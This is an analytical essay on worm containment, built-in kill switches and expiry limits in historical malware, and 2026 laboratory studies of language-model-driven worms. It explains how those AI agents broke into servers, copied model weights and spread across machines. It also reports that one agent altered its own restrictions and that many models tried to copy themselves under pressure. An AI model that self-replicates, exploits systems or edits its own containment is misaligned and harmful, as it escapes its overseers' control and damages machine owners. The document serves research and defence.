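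*Internet Quarantine* examines what an automatic defence would need to do to contain a worm like Code Red. Moore and colleagues simulated 360,000 vulnerable machines, each making ten infection attempts a second once infected, and counted a defence as fully effective if no more than 1 per cent of them were infected after 24 hours. Chance in the first few infections made a large difference to the results. Without any defence, the worm had infected 55 per cent of the machines after four hours on average, but 80 per cent in one of the unluckier runs. The researchers judged defences by these bad cases, using the infection level that 95 per cent of runs stayed within.

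They compared two kinds of defence. *Address blacklisting* blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so defenders have to identify each new victim separately. *Content filtering* blocks any message that contains the worm's recognisable code, so they need to identify the worm only once. In the ideal case, every machine in the world takes part.

Blacklisting worked if the system reacted to each infection within 20 minutes. At the simulated speed, an infected machine needs about 20 minutes on average to infect another. If the system cuts it off sooner, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. The real Code Red was slower than the simulated one, so its limit would have been nearer 35 minutes. With content filtering, defenders had two hours from the start of the outbreak to react.

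Faster worms leave much less time to react. To keep infections below 10 per cent when a worm makes 100 attempts a second, blacklisting has to start within 3 minutes and content filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts a second, content filtering has to start within 2 minutes. A worm that fast would have a K of about five per minute, somewhat less than the estimate for Slammer. Operators took up to an hour to begin blocking Slammer on a large scale.

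Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everybody takes part and gave the content filters a two-hour reaction time:

- If the customers of 75 per cent of the internet's networks filtered traffic at their own borders, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day.
- If the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that passed through them, it infected fewer than 5 per cent.

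The providers contain worms better because they carry other people's traffic. The ten largest handled almost 90 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines. But even when the 100 largest took part, a worm making 100 attempts a second could infect 18 per cent of machines in a day, however fast the filters reacted, because about 1 per cent of the paths remained open. No such system existed, and Moore and colleagues thought building one would be daunting.

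### What the models leave out

Staniford and colleagues treat the vulnerable population as fixed, with nobody patching, disconnecting or switching off a machine during the outbreak. This is nearly true for a worm that finishes in minutes, but it is a poor assumption for one that takes weeks, because people have time to respond. Administrators worked out and shared the main repairs for the Morris worm in about a day. The 16 days in the example therefore apply only if everyone ignores the worm.

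The equation also assumes that every machine can reach every other one. Much of the damage in later outbreaks happened on private networks, where this isn't true. Counting vulnerable machines on the public internet or monitoring unused addresses would not have shown how fast NotPetya was spreading through Merck. Code Red probably had uncounted victims on private networks too. Moore and colleagues found 390 infected machines with addresses reserved for such networks, and took them as a sign that many more had been missed.

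The models' most serious limitation for AI-driven worms is that they assume a worm's methods stay the same. Patching a single flaw no longer removes a machine from the vulnerable population when the worm is like the one Guan and colleagues built. Evidence on how fast such a worm can spread comes mainly from laboratory results so far.

A worm whose code changed from copy to copy would also weaken content filtering, the better of the two defences. *Internet Quarantine* assumes that all copies contain the same recognisable code. Moore and colleagues note that if each copy looked different, defenders would need a new signature for every infected machine, and filtering would work no better than blacklisting. In their ideal case, with the whole world taking part, defenders would then have 20 minutes to react to a worm like Code Red, instead of two hours.

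## Kill switches and other limits built into worms

People are too slow to contain a fast worm, so it matters whether the worm has built-in limits that will stop it. Many worms have expiry dates, caps on copying, lists of places to avoid or kill switches. A few of these limits have worked well, but most have failed or made little difference, and some that helped defenders were included for another purpose.

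### The worm at Xerox PARC

An early kill switch comes from a research experiment. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe worms they ran at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, on a network of more than 100 Alto computers. Many stood idle at night, and the two researchers wanted to use them together for large computations.

Each worm consisted of segments running on separate machines. To add a machine, a segment tried the network's addresses in order until it found an idle machine. It then sent that machine a request to restart over the network and load a copy of the worm. The segments exchanged messages regularly, and if one stopped responding, the rest treated it as failed and started a replacement on another machine.

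The worms couldn't take over a machine that was in use, because the Altos' design made it impossible to force a restart over the network. Shoch and Hupp also omitted the software for writing to a disk, in case someone had left a disk in an idle machine. They knew of no worm that had tried to write to a local disk.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted a machine, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted and could still spread but no longer start properly on a new machine, so the worm never reached its intended size and kept looking for more machines. Nobody could tell which computers still held working copies, and some were in locked rooms.

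The researchers had prepared for something like this because of what they call an "ill-formed but very real concern". They used a separate program to send a stop command over the network, and every copy stopped. About 100 crashed machines remained around the building.

This kill switch worked because the researchers ran the network, the message could reach every copy, and the corruption had not damaged the part of the program that handled the message.

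Shoch and Hupp also found that network faults could make a worm grow. Suppose a two-segment worm runs on machines at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the equipment in the middle. Each segment loses contact with the other, treats it as dead, and starts a replacement on another machine. After someone reconnects the cable, the worm occupies four machines instead of two.

To prevent this, the researchers had the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly received no messages from the others shut itself down. The researchers also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large.

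After these changes, they report, the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. But the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev writes in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994) that the crashes forced the researchers to end the experiments. I'd trust the first-hand account over his. He also dates the program to 1982, but Shoch and Hupp had described it in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* in 1980.

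### Limits that work without an operator

In *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation* (2013), Raymond, Conti and colleagues surveyed the limits in 18 malicious programs, from a 1982 virus to the spyware Flame in 2012. They call a limit *passive* if the program applies it by checking its surroundings, and *active* if a person outside the program decides. A *hybrid* limit combines the two, as when a program checks a computer's configuration before contacting its operator.

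Some limits restrict where a worm spreads or how many copies it makes, while others restrict what it does or for how long.

A worm with an **expiry date** reads the computer's clock and stops after a set day. Ten of the 18 programs had a date rule, but about half of these rules only timed an attack or another action. The Jerusalem virus, for example, ran its payload on any Friday the 13th.

Code Red stopped spreading after the 19th of each month and could start again on the 1st of the next. Copies on machines with the wrong date did not follow this schedule. Code Red II was instead set to stop permanently on 1 October 2001.

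Welchia, a 2003 worm, tried to remove the Blaster worm from infected computers and install the missing patch. Its author programmed it to stop on 1 January 2004. Raymond and colleagues give this date but don't report whether the copies actually stopped. Even if they all did, Welchia had already been entering computers without their owners' permission for months.

A worm's author has to choose its expiry date before knowing how fast it will spread. Slammer had nearly finished spreading within minutes, so even an expiry date one day after its release would hardly have reduced the number of computers it infected.

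**Infection counters** limit how many times a copy can spread. Melissa, a 1999 email worm, sent itself to only 50 entries in a victim's address book, but each new victim's computer could send it to another 50. If every recipient had opened the attachment and no address had appeared twice, the third round alone would have reached 125,000 people.

Stuxnet's limit of three computers per USB stick had the same weakness. Raymond and colleagues say the limit did not work at all, but they cite a blog post, and Symantec's analysis suggests the code worked as written.

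A worm can limit its total number of copies only if there is a way to track how many exist. The Xerox worm's segments did this by staying in contact, and the limit failed when a network fault separated them. Keeping count would be much harder for a hostile worm spread over thousands of networks, and the extra traffic could reveal it.

**Target checks** like the one in Stuxnet limit where a worm's payload runs, and similar checks can limit where the worm spreads. The first version of Conficker did not infect computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout or internet address, and the email worm MyDoom avoided certain domains, including those of the US government and military.

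A target check is only as reliable as the worm author's information about the target, and it can reveal the target to anyone who analyses the worm. Raymond and colleagues point out that Iran might have tightened its defences if someone had analysed Stuxnet before it damaged any centrifuges.

Gauss, a malicious program found in 2012, used encryption to avoid this problem. It calculated the key to its payload from details of the computer it was on, such as the installed software. On any computer other than an intended target, the key was wrong and the payload stayed unreadable. Researchers had still not decrypted it when Raymond and colleagues wrote their paper. Someone who copies a program can delete an ordinary check, but to unlock Gauss's payload they would need information that the program does not contain.

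**Local markers** are signs on a computer that stop a program from infecting it or running. Most of the 18 programs checked whether they had already infected a machine, usually because the check helped the program itself work. The Stoned virus of 1987, for example, moved a floppy disk's startup record to another part of the disk, and a second infection would have overwritten the moved record.

Owners can also use a marker to protect their machines. Code Red did not infect a machine that contained a file with a particular name, and NotPetya made a similar check. For both worms, owners had to create the file on every machine in advance.

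Bontchev describes the opposite rule, which the early virus researcher Fred Cohen proposed for a self-copying maintenance program. The program would run only where an administrator had created a file permitting it. This is much safer for everyone else, because a computer stays uninfected if its owner does nothing. But Bontchev notes that an attacker could easily remove the check.

### Kill switches and removal commands

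A remote kill switch works only if the signal reaches the running copies and they act on it. Flame's operators could send a module from their servers that erased the program from an infected computer. Raymond and colleagues describe this module but not how well it worked. The module could have reached only computers that were switched on and still in contact with the servers. Stuxnet's creators lost contact with many of their copies when Iran blocked the connections.

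Removing a program also does not undo what it has already done. Erasing Flame, a spying program, would not have returned any stolen information. Removal alone does not repair the flaw that let a worm in, either.

It also matters who can use the kill switch. Anyone could have stopped most copies of WannaCry by registering a domain for about ten dollars. Bontchev worried that an attacker could disrupt useful programs by sending them a false order to stop, so he wanted them to accept only orders with a valid digital signature, which proves who sent a message.

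In a hostile worm, the same precaution would be bad for the victims. If WannaCry's kill switch had required its authors' signature, Hutchins could not have stopped the worm. Such a switch helps other people only if the author is willing and able to use it.

### Ten limits compared

| Program | Limit | Purpose | Did it work? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm | Stop message | Emergency stop | Yes, but about 100 machines had already crashed | The message reached every copy |
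| Morris worm | Thinning out duplicates | Reduce the load and avoid notice | No | One copy in seven was exempt, and the check often failed on busy machines |
| Code Red | Monthly date rule | Set a timetable for its actions | Partly | Machines with the wrong date kept spreading it |
| Welchia | Expiry on 1 January 2004 | Presumably to end the worm after a few months | Not established | Evidence covers the rule, not its result |
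| Stuxnet | Target check | Confine the sabotage | Yes, as far as anyone has reported | Its authors knew the plant's equipment in detail |
| Stuxnet | Three computers per USB stick | Slow the spread | Very little | Each infected computer could infect more sticks |
| Stuxnet | Expiry on 24 June 2012 | End the spread | Too late to contain it | The date came two years after the worm's discovery |
| Flame | Removal command | Let operators erase copies | Not established | It needed contact with the operators' servers |
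| WannaCry | Domain check | Probably to avoid analysis | It halted most of the damage, probably by accident | One registration affected every copy that could reach the domain |
| NotPetya | Local file | Probably to avoid running twice | Only on prepared machines | Each machine needed the file in advance |

Only the Xerox message and the WannaCry domain stopped copies on many machines at once, and both required a person to act. Stuxnet's target check has the best record of the limits that worked automatically, but it did not reduce the number of infected computers.

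The table also shows that a limit may have little to do with protecting bystanders, as in the Morris worm and probably WannaCry. Such limits show that an author could make a program behave differently under certain conditions, but not that the author was trying to prevent harm.

### The case for controllable attack programs

Some specialists argue that states should build better limits into their attack programs. Raymond and colleagues start from the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to keep incidental harm proportionate. If a state would otherwise bomb a factory, a program that disables the factory's equipment could cause fewer deaths. They cite Stuxnet as evidence that a target check can keep a payload inactive on machines other than its target.

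They propose combining checks on, for example, attached equipment, network addresses, installed software and the user's identity. The more an attacker knows about the target, the more precisely these checks can identify it. Attackers also have a selfish reason to limit their programs, because one that spreads widely is more likely to be noticed.

However, some of the measures that Raymond and colleagues recommend amount to not using a worm. To avoid infecting the wrong computers, they suggest removing the program's ability to copy itself and delivering it by targeted email. To keep the payload from running in the wrong place, one option they give is having a person activate it. They acknowledge that targeted email is less reliable, because the emails can arouse suspicion and usually need someone to open a file or click a link.

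In *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021), Adams, Aitel and colleagues accept that states will continue to attack one another's computers, and propose that states agree on technical rules for these attacks. Under the proposed rules, a worm should have clear limits on where it can go, an operator should be able to stop it at any time, and it should check its surroundings before acting. Developers should first test their programs on model networks.

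Two spying campaigns, neither of which used a worm, illustrate the difference that restraint can make. In one, Russian operators put a back door into SolarWinds software, and the altered software reached thousands of organisations. The operators disabled almost all these back doors without using them. In the other, which the White House blamed on Chinese government operatives, attackers broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers indiscriminately. They left back doors with easily guessed passwords, which exposed tens of thousands of networks to criminals.

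Adams and colleagues also claim that, in almost all cases, "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". Stuxnet supports this only for its payload, since its ability to recognise its target did not stop it from infecting other machines.

They seem to have in mind a worm that follows more detailed rules written by its developers. A worm that decided for itself which targets were acceptable would be smarter in a different way, and they don't show that it would be safer.

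### Objections from antivirus researchers

Bontchev collected the best-known objections by asking members of an online virus forum why they opposed "beneficial" viruses. He grouped their answers into 12 reasons, including loss of control, wasted resources, bugs that the author can't fix after release, and possible misuse by others. Cobb and Lee (2014), in *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason*, apply his list to malware that states consider justified. Both worked for ESET, which sells antivirus software, but their objections don't depend on trusting the company.

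One objection to worms like Welchia, which removed Blaster and installed the patch, is that an ordinary program can do the same job without copying itself. Owners could have run one themselves. Many owners don't install patches promptly, but that doesn't give a stranger permission to change their computers, and the stranger can't know what else those computers are doing.

A virus can also cause harm by asking for permission before it infects a program. Bontchev imagines one that reaches a hospital computer controlling life-critical equipment. If the virus interrupts an urgent task to ask, and nobody is there to answer, the delay could kill a patient.

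#### Testing at full scale

Worms, like any software, can have bugs. A software company can usually withdraw a faulty product or send its customers a fix, but a worm's author may have no way to reach every copy. Bontchev adds that a worm can spread to computers that did not exist when it was written, so its author could not have tested it on them.

Cobb and Lee ask what would happen if the target changed its equipment or software just before an attack. They note that software companies test their products extensively and still have engineers standing by at release. Raymond and colleagues admit that undesired effects are always possible, and Adams and colleagues say that testing is not infallible.

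Limits are especially hard to test because some fail only under conditions the outbreak creates. Morris's thinning rule, for example, worked worst on machines that were already overloaded. A trial on a few dozen computers could easily miss such problems, and nobody can safely test a worldwide outbreak on the internet.

#### Copies without the limit

An attack program usually reaches its target intact, so anyone who finds it, including the target, can study and reuse it. Cobb and Lee compare it to a spear that the enemy can throw back. They regard misuse, which Bontchev had called possible, as inevitable now that criminals trade the parts of an attack. They cite Stuxnet's use of stolen certificates, which later became common in malware aimed at bank accounts.

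Someone who reuses a program can remove its limits. Within days of the WannaCry outbreak, a version without the domain check appeared, though it did little known damage. Encrypting the payload, as in Gauss, makes it harder to reuse. After an attack, attackers can also tell the software's maker about the flaw they exploited so that people can patch it, but then they can't use it in later attacks.

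Cobb and Lee want an attacker to be able to control a program in every environment it may infect. This standard is very demanding, and a government choosing between a worm and an air strike may reasonably accept some uncertainty. But a worm whose limits fail can do harm on the other side of the world, far beyond the area that a stray bomb would damage.

Better limits also require a developer who wants them. Raymond and colleagues say that their framework is of little use to people who write malicious programs without regard for ethics. It could have helped Stuxnet's developers, but it would probably have made no difference to NotPetya, whose developers seem to have cared little about harm outside Ukraine.

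### Limits inside and outside the program

A worm's author controls its expiry dates, counters and target checks, which are built into every copy. Other people control the defenses outside the worm, such as patches, firewalls and traffic filters. A kill switch works only if someone outside sends a signal and the worm's code responds by stopping. The Xerox worm watcher was also outside the worm, but it still needed some way to make the segments stop.

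Bontchev's own design for acceptable self-copying programs puts the main limit outside them. It would work as follows:

1. A company publishes a program with a digital signature.
2. An administrator who wants the program sends a signed request for it.
3. The program arrives through an agreed route, and the receiving machine checks its signature.
4. If there is no valid request or the signature is wrong, the machine does not accept the program.

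Changing the program would invalidate its signature, so the receiving machine would refuse an altered copy. Bontchev concedes that a signature shows where a program came from but does not prove that it is harmless. NotPetya later demonstrated this problem when it arrived through a legitimate company's software. The scheme also does not stop a worm that enters through a vulnerability, because such a worm can arrive without being requested.

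Even so, whether a limit is inside or outside the program matters greatly when the program can rewrite itself. Copies of a classical worm normally contain the same instructions, so they inherit its limits. A program that changes its own code as it spreads may lose a limit by accident or remove one that interferes with its task.

A worm can lose its expiry date even if the loss is unlikely in any single copy. Suppose a worm makes 100,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the date. On average, about ten copies would lose it, and the chance that none did would be only about 1 in 22,000. The altered copies would pass the change on, and after the expiry date they would be the only ones still spreading.

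The same reasoning applies to infection counters, target checks, checks for local markers and the code that responds to a kill switch. A copy that loses a limit on spreading can also infect more machines than the other copies. On the night of the Xerox crashes, the corrupted worm still responded to the stop message, but a different error could have destroyed the code that handled it.

Leaving out an ability is safer than adding an instruction not to use it. The Xerox worm had no software for writing to disks, and random corruption was very unlikely to produce any that worked. But a program that could write new code might add the missing ability. Encryption like Gauss's would still keep the original payload locked on the wrong computer, though a program that could write its own payload might not need the original.

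An AI-driven worm might drop the limits its author gave it, but it could not remove a patch from a computer it had not yet entered. It might find a different vulnerability there, so one patch would not always be enough. The owner can still install patches and disconnect the computer from other networks without trusting the worm's author.

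## Laboratory tests of worms driven by language models

Between May and October 2026, three groups of researchers published tests of whether a language model can drive a worm. Installing a working copy on a new machine is much harder for such a worm than for a classical one. Slammer fitted into a single network packet, but an AI-driven worm needs a language model, whose weights (trained parameters) can take up tens of gigabytes. The worm must either copy the weights to a machine powerful enough to run the model or keep querying a model running elsewhere.

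Earlier tests examined the necessary skills one at a time. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) built *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining computing power and other resources, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, setting up the copy on a new computer, and keeping it there. The leading models of the time succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving fast, but Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication. The models were good at using computing providers' websites but bad at setting up copies and keeping access to them. The UK's AI Security Institute, which published the work, cautioned that even a model that passed every task might not manage the whole sequence.

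The 2026 tests combined the steps, though each left something out. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, released a worm on a simulated company network. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues, working for the Berkeley AI safety group Palisade Research, had models break into servers and install copies of themselves there. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used cheap consumer hardware and published their results on 12 October as *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

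| Step | Guan and colleagues | Air and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding machines | The worm searched a network of 33 | The prompt named the next target | The agent searched a network of eight |
| Breaking in | Through planted vulnerabilities | Through one planted vulnerability per server | Left out, because a port was open without a login |
| Installing a model | Only in a separate test | Yes | A large model installed a much smaller one |
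| Spreading further | Up to seven generations | Three hops | All eight machines in four of five trials |

In all three tests, the researchers told the model to spread. Air and colleagues distinguish the ability to follow such an order from a model's tendency to copy itself without one. On that tendency, they cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that over half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers.

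### Breaking into 33 machines

Guan and colleagues simulated their network of servers, workstations and small connected devices in software. Each machine had at least one vulnerability. Some of these vulnerabilities were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry exploited, and others were general weaknesses such as default passwords. The worm started on one computer with no information about the others. An open-weight model from 2025 chose its attacks. The model can run on a single graphics processor (GPU), but needs one with about 80 gigabytes of memory, several times what a home computer has.

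A model of this size easily loses track of what it has already tried. Guan and colleagues therefore built a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model information and carries out its commands. The harness stored the information the worm had gathered, looked up documents on known vulnerabilities and handled routine jobs such as transferring files. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underrated small models by testing them without enough such support.

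Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human intervention. On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The researchers report that it exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but they divided the 23.1 machines by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified. As a share of all 33 machines, the figure is 70 per cent. Their figure for copying, 61.8 per cent, is a share of all 33 machines.

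The worm succeeded in 44 per cent of its individual attempts to take over a machine. In two-thirds of the failures, it had chosen a suitable attack but made mistakes in the code. It made up for these failures by trying again. Copies shared the passwords they found and reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine at once.

Some machines were probably much harder to take over than others. The worm took over 70 per cent of them in a week, but if every attempt had the same independent 44 per cent chance of success, five attempts per machine would have been enough to take over about 94 per cent. The success rates for different kinds of attack also suggest that difficulty varied. The worm succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts to gain administrator rights on a Linux machine where it already had a foothold, but in fewer than half of attempts against web applications.

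Guan and colleagues set up three more machines with vulnerabilities published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 per cent). It could look up public information about the vulnerabilities, and for two of the three it retrieved a document with instructions for exploiting the flaw. The test therefore shows that the worm can follow new instructions, but not whether it could discover an unknown flaw.

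That ability is still dangerous, since many owners had not installed the patch against WannaCry almost two months after its release. Guan and colleagues expect that a worm like theirs could exploit a new vulnerability within hours of its publication.

The agent sometimes altered its own restrictions, which is why Guan and colleagues enforced containment from outside the machines it could control.

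### Carrying the model along

In Guan and colleagues' main runs, every copy of the worm sent its queries to a shared pool instead of bringing its own model, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a machine with a GPU, got it working and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

Guan and colleagues say the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines the worm reached, because copies without a working model of their own would have used one set up earlier. They concede that the pool may have made the worm spread faster. Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, that "self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here". "Self-replicating" is well supported, but "self-sustaining" goes too far, since no run tested whether the worm could survive for a week on only the computing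 power it had taken over.

Air and colleagues tested breaking in and installing the model in a single run. One agent had to break into a web server that had a planted vulnerability and obtain a login. With the open-weight models, it then handed over to a second agent, which copied the weights, the software that runs them and the harness. The run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

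| Model | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| *Open-weight models* | | |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| *Commercial models* | | |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
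| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

Air and colleagues report the middle column, which leaves out refusals. This makes a large difference for some models, such as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which refused in 77 of 124 runs, and GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of 82. For open-weight models, the middle column is the better measure of the danger, because an attacker who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that no robust protection against that exists yet. With a commercial model, refusals are one of the obstacles an attacker faces.

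The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of replicating themselves. The 81 per cent figure is the rate for breaking into an easy server and setting up that copy.

The Qwen models had more trouble copying themselves than breaking into the server. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the server in 64 per cent of runs, but its second agent found the model files on the original machine in only 26 per cent. The AI Security Institute had warned about this problem with *RepliBench*, as losses at each step add up.

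Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside commentator, Casanova-Mazet, who says that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory". This is a fair description of the Claude results. The rise from 2 successes in 36 to 29 in 36 is far too large to be chance, and the two models came out only nine months apart. The evidence for improvement among small open-weight models is weaker. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made four working copies and the previous version, which is the same size, made none, but there were so few runs that the difference could easily be luck.

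#### Four machines in four countries

Air and colleagues rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India to find out whether a copy of the model could carry on the attack. They gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine and left it alone. It broke into the American server, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the next one to the Indian server, each time through a different kind of vulnerability. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

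The prompt contained no attack code and did not describe the later targets. However, the researchers had stored the address of the next target on each machine, so the copies did not have to search for it. Each server also had a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few real web servers have.

This one chain shows that the sequence is possible, but not how often it would work. Air and colleagues measured success rates in a different set-up with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and found 19, 9 and 6 per cent for three successive hops. At those rates, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three.

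Landymore's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a much broader conclusion from Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, who thinks a rogue AI will soon be impossible to shut down because it could copy itself to thousands of machines. To do that, a model would have to reliably find suitable machines and keep control of them while their owners tried to remove it. Air and colleagues did not test either ability.

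### Television boxes

Most machines on the internet don't have an 80-gigabyte GPU, so Zhou and Freeman investigated whether a model could spread across cheap household devices instead. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three separate experiments.

In one test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model with nine billion parameters, had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, including small Nvidia circuit boards, Apple computers and a Google AI chip. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, on volny.centrum.cz, reports that its success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation left notes for the next. A worm could improve in this way without anyone retraining the model.

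Another experiment used 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. None had more than 4 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers split Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. Each box ran part of the model and passed its result to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, a rate of about 34,000 a day. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a day's output would be about 25,000 words.

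In the third experiment, which tested spreading, Zhou and Freeman set up eight machines in Google's cloud that imitated Android devices, cut them off from the internet with a firewall, and left a maintenance port open on each without a password. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server. It installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached.

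No small model completed the cycle by itself. The researchers let the small models query a larger one, but the small models did not use it effectively. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the cycle without help. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" succeeded, so some closed models apparently did too.

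Tom's Hardware concludes that the threat isn't practical yet, because the models that can do the whole job are too large to fit on the devices. Just holding GLM-5.2 in memory would take more than 250 television boxes of the kind Zhou and Freeman bought.

### Days instead of minutes

The evidence so far suggests that AI-driven worms would be slow. Guan and colleagues' worm needed about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, because every target required hundreds of calls to the language model. By contrast, NotPetya spread through Merck in minutes. The number of infected machines in the Toronto runs also grew steadily at first, rather than doubling at regular intervals as the standard spread equation predicts. A network of 33 machines is too small to show whether this pattern would hold in a larger outbreak.

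Moving the model also takes time. At two bytes per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues used is 54 gigabytes, which would take 72 minutes to transfer over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A network operator can also notice a transfer of that size. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, though no one had suggested it. That download is just as large, but it looks much more like normal traffic than a transfer between two unrelated machines.

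Household devices would be slower still. If an attack takes 300 calls to the model and each answer is 500 tokens long, 15 television boxes would need about four and a half days to generate the 150,000 tokens, not counting the time to process the prompts. According to volny.centrum.cz, setup alone took 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one.

News reports differ on Anthropic's estimate of how quickly the number of copies would double. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* says roughly a day, while Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* says it could take days. The one-day figure fits the shortest set-up time, and the longer figure fits the rest.

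Even a huge number of infected devices would add up to little computing power. Zhou and Freeman use the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices. In groups of 15, those devices could run about 133,000 copies of a model, but their combined computing power would be at most that of 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. This supports the critics who say that such a worm could not gather enough computing power to do much. It doesn't rebut Anthropic's other point, that nobody could shut down so many scattered copies at once.

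Slow spread gives defenders a chance they never had with Slammer. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) describes how internet providers responded to Mirai, an earlier network of hijacked home devices, by isolating infected customers and cleaning up 92 per cent of the infections in 14 days. At a steady rate, that halves the number of infected devices about every four days. If providers everywhere did the same and nothing became reinfected, a worm that doubled more slowly than that would die out, while one that doubled every day would keep spreading. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a worm takes one day or several to double, which the experiments don't settle.

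Guan and colleagues expect the delay to shrink as chips and models become more efficient. They also point out that an AI-driven worm costs the attacker nothing extra for each new victim, since the victims' machines supply the computing power. The attacker may therefore be willing to wait a few weeks.

### Planted flaws and absent defenders

Every machine in the Toronto network was vulnerable and could be reached from every other. The network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody monitored it. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and call the network's layout a worst case. They argue that these conditions limit how mature this particular worm is, but that the threat it represents does not depend on them. They add that they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and that errors in attack code should become rarer as models improve.

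The reply defends the claim that such a worm is possible, but it doesn't show how far one would spread. If only one machine in ten had been vulnerable, and the worm had spent as long on each secure machine as on each vulnerable one, it would have needed something like 50 days instead of five to break into half the vulnerable machines. It might give up sooner on a secure machine, but monitoring software looks for failed attempts. The worm also left many other traces, such as regular connections on unusual ports and the same passwords used on one machine after another. A worm built to hide would leave fewer, but no one has tested how well a small model could hide its traces.

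Air and colleagues' servers were even easier to attack, because each had a single simple vulnerability and no other defences. The researchers chose four types of vulnerability that regularly appear in real software, so the types of flaw were realistic, but the level of difficulty was not.

Anthropic's study drew the most criticism. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that it showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had engineered the set-up to succeed. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) quotes Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a researcher at Anthropic's competitor Meta, who called it interesting engineering but not yet evidence of worms spreading in the real world. In Global News' *Rogue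 AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sees "vendor exaggeration".

Anthropic's own post describes much of what the critics object to. Anthropic says that the open port makes the result an upper bound on real-world success, and that the directing model ran elsewhere because the simulated devices were too small to run it. It also says that it has not shown a rogue system spreading across real household devices. Zhou and Freeman left out the break-in because earlier work had shown that small models can exploit vulnerabilities.

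That last argument is weaker than it looks. The Toronto worm broke into machines with a model that needs an 80-gigabyte GPU and an elaborate harness, and a television box can't run that model or anything close to it. If one model succeeds at one step and a different model succeeds at another, that doesn't show that any single model can do both. Kurtzer is right that nothing in the experiment replicated itself in the strict sense, because GLM-5.2 installed a different model from the one issuing the commands.

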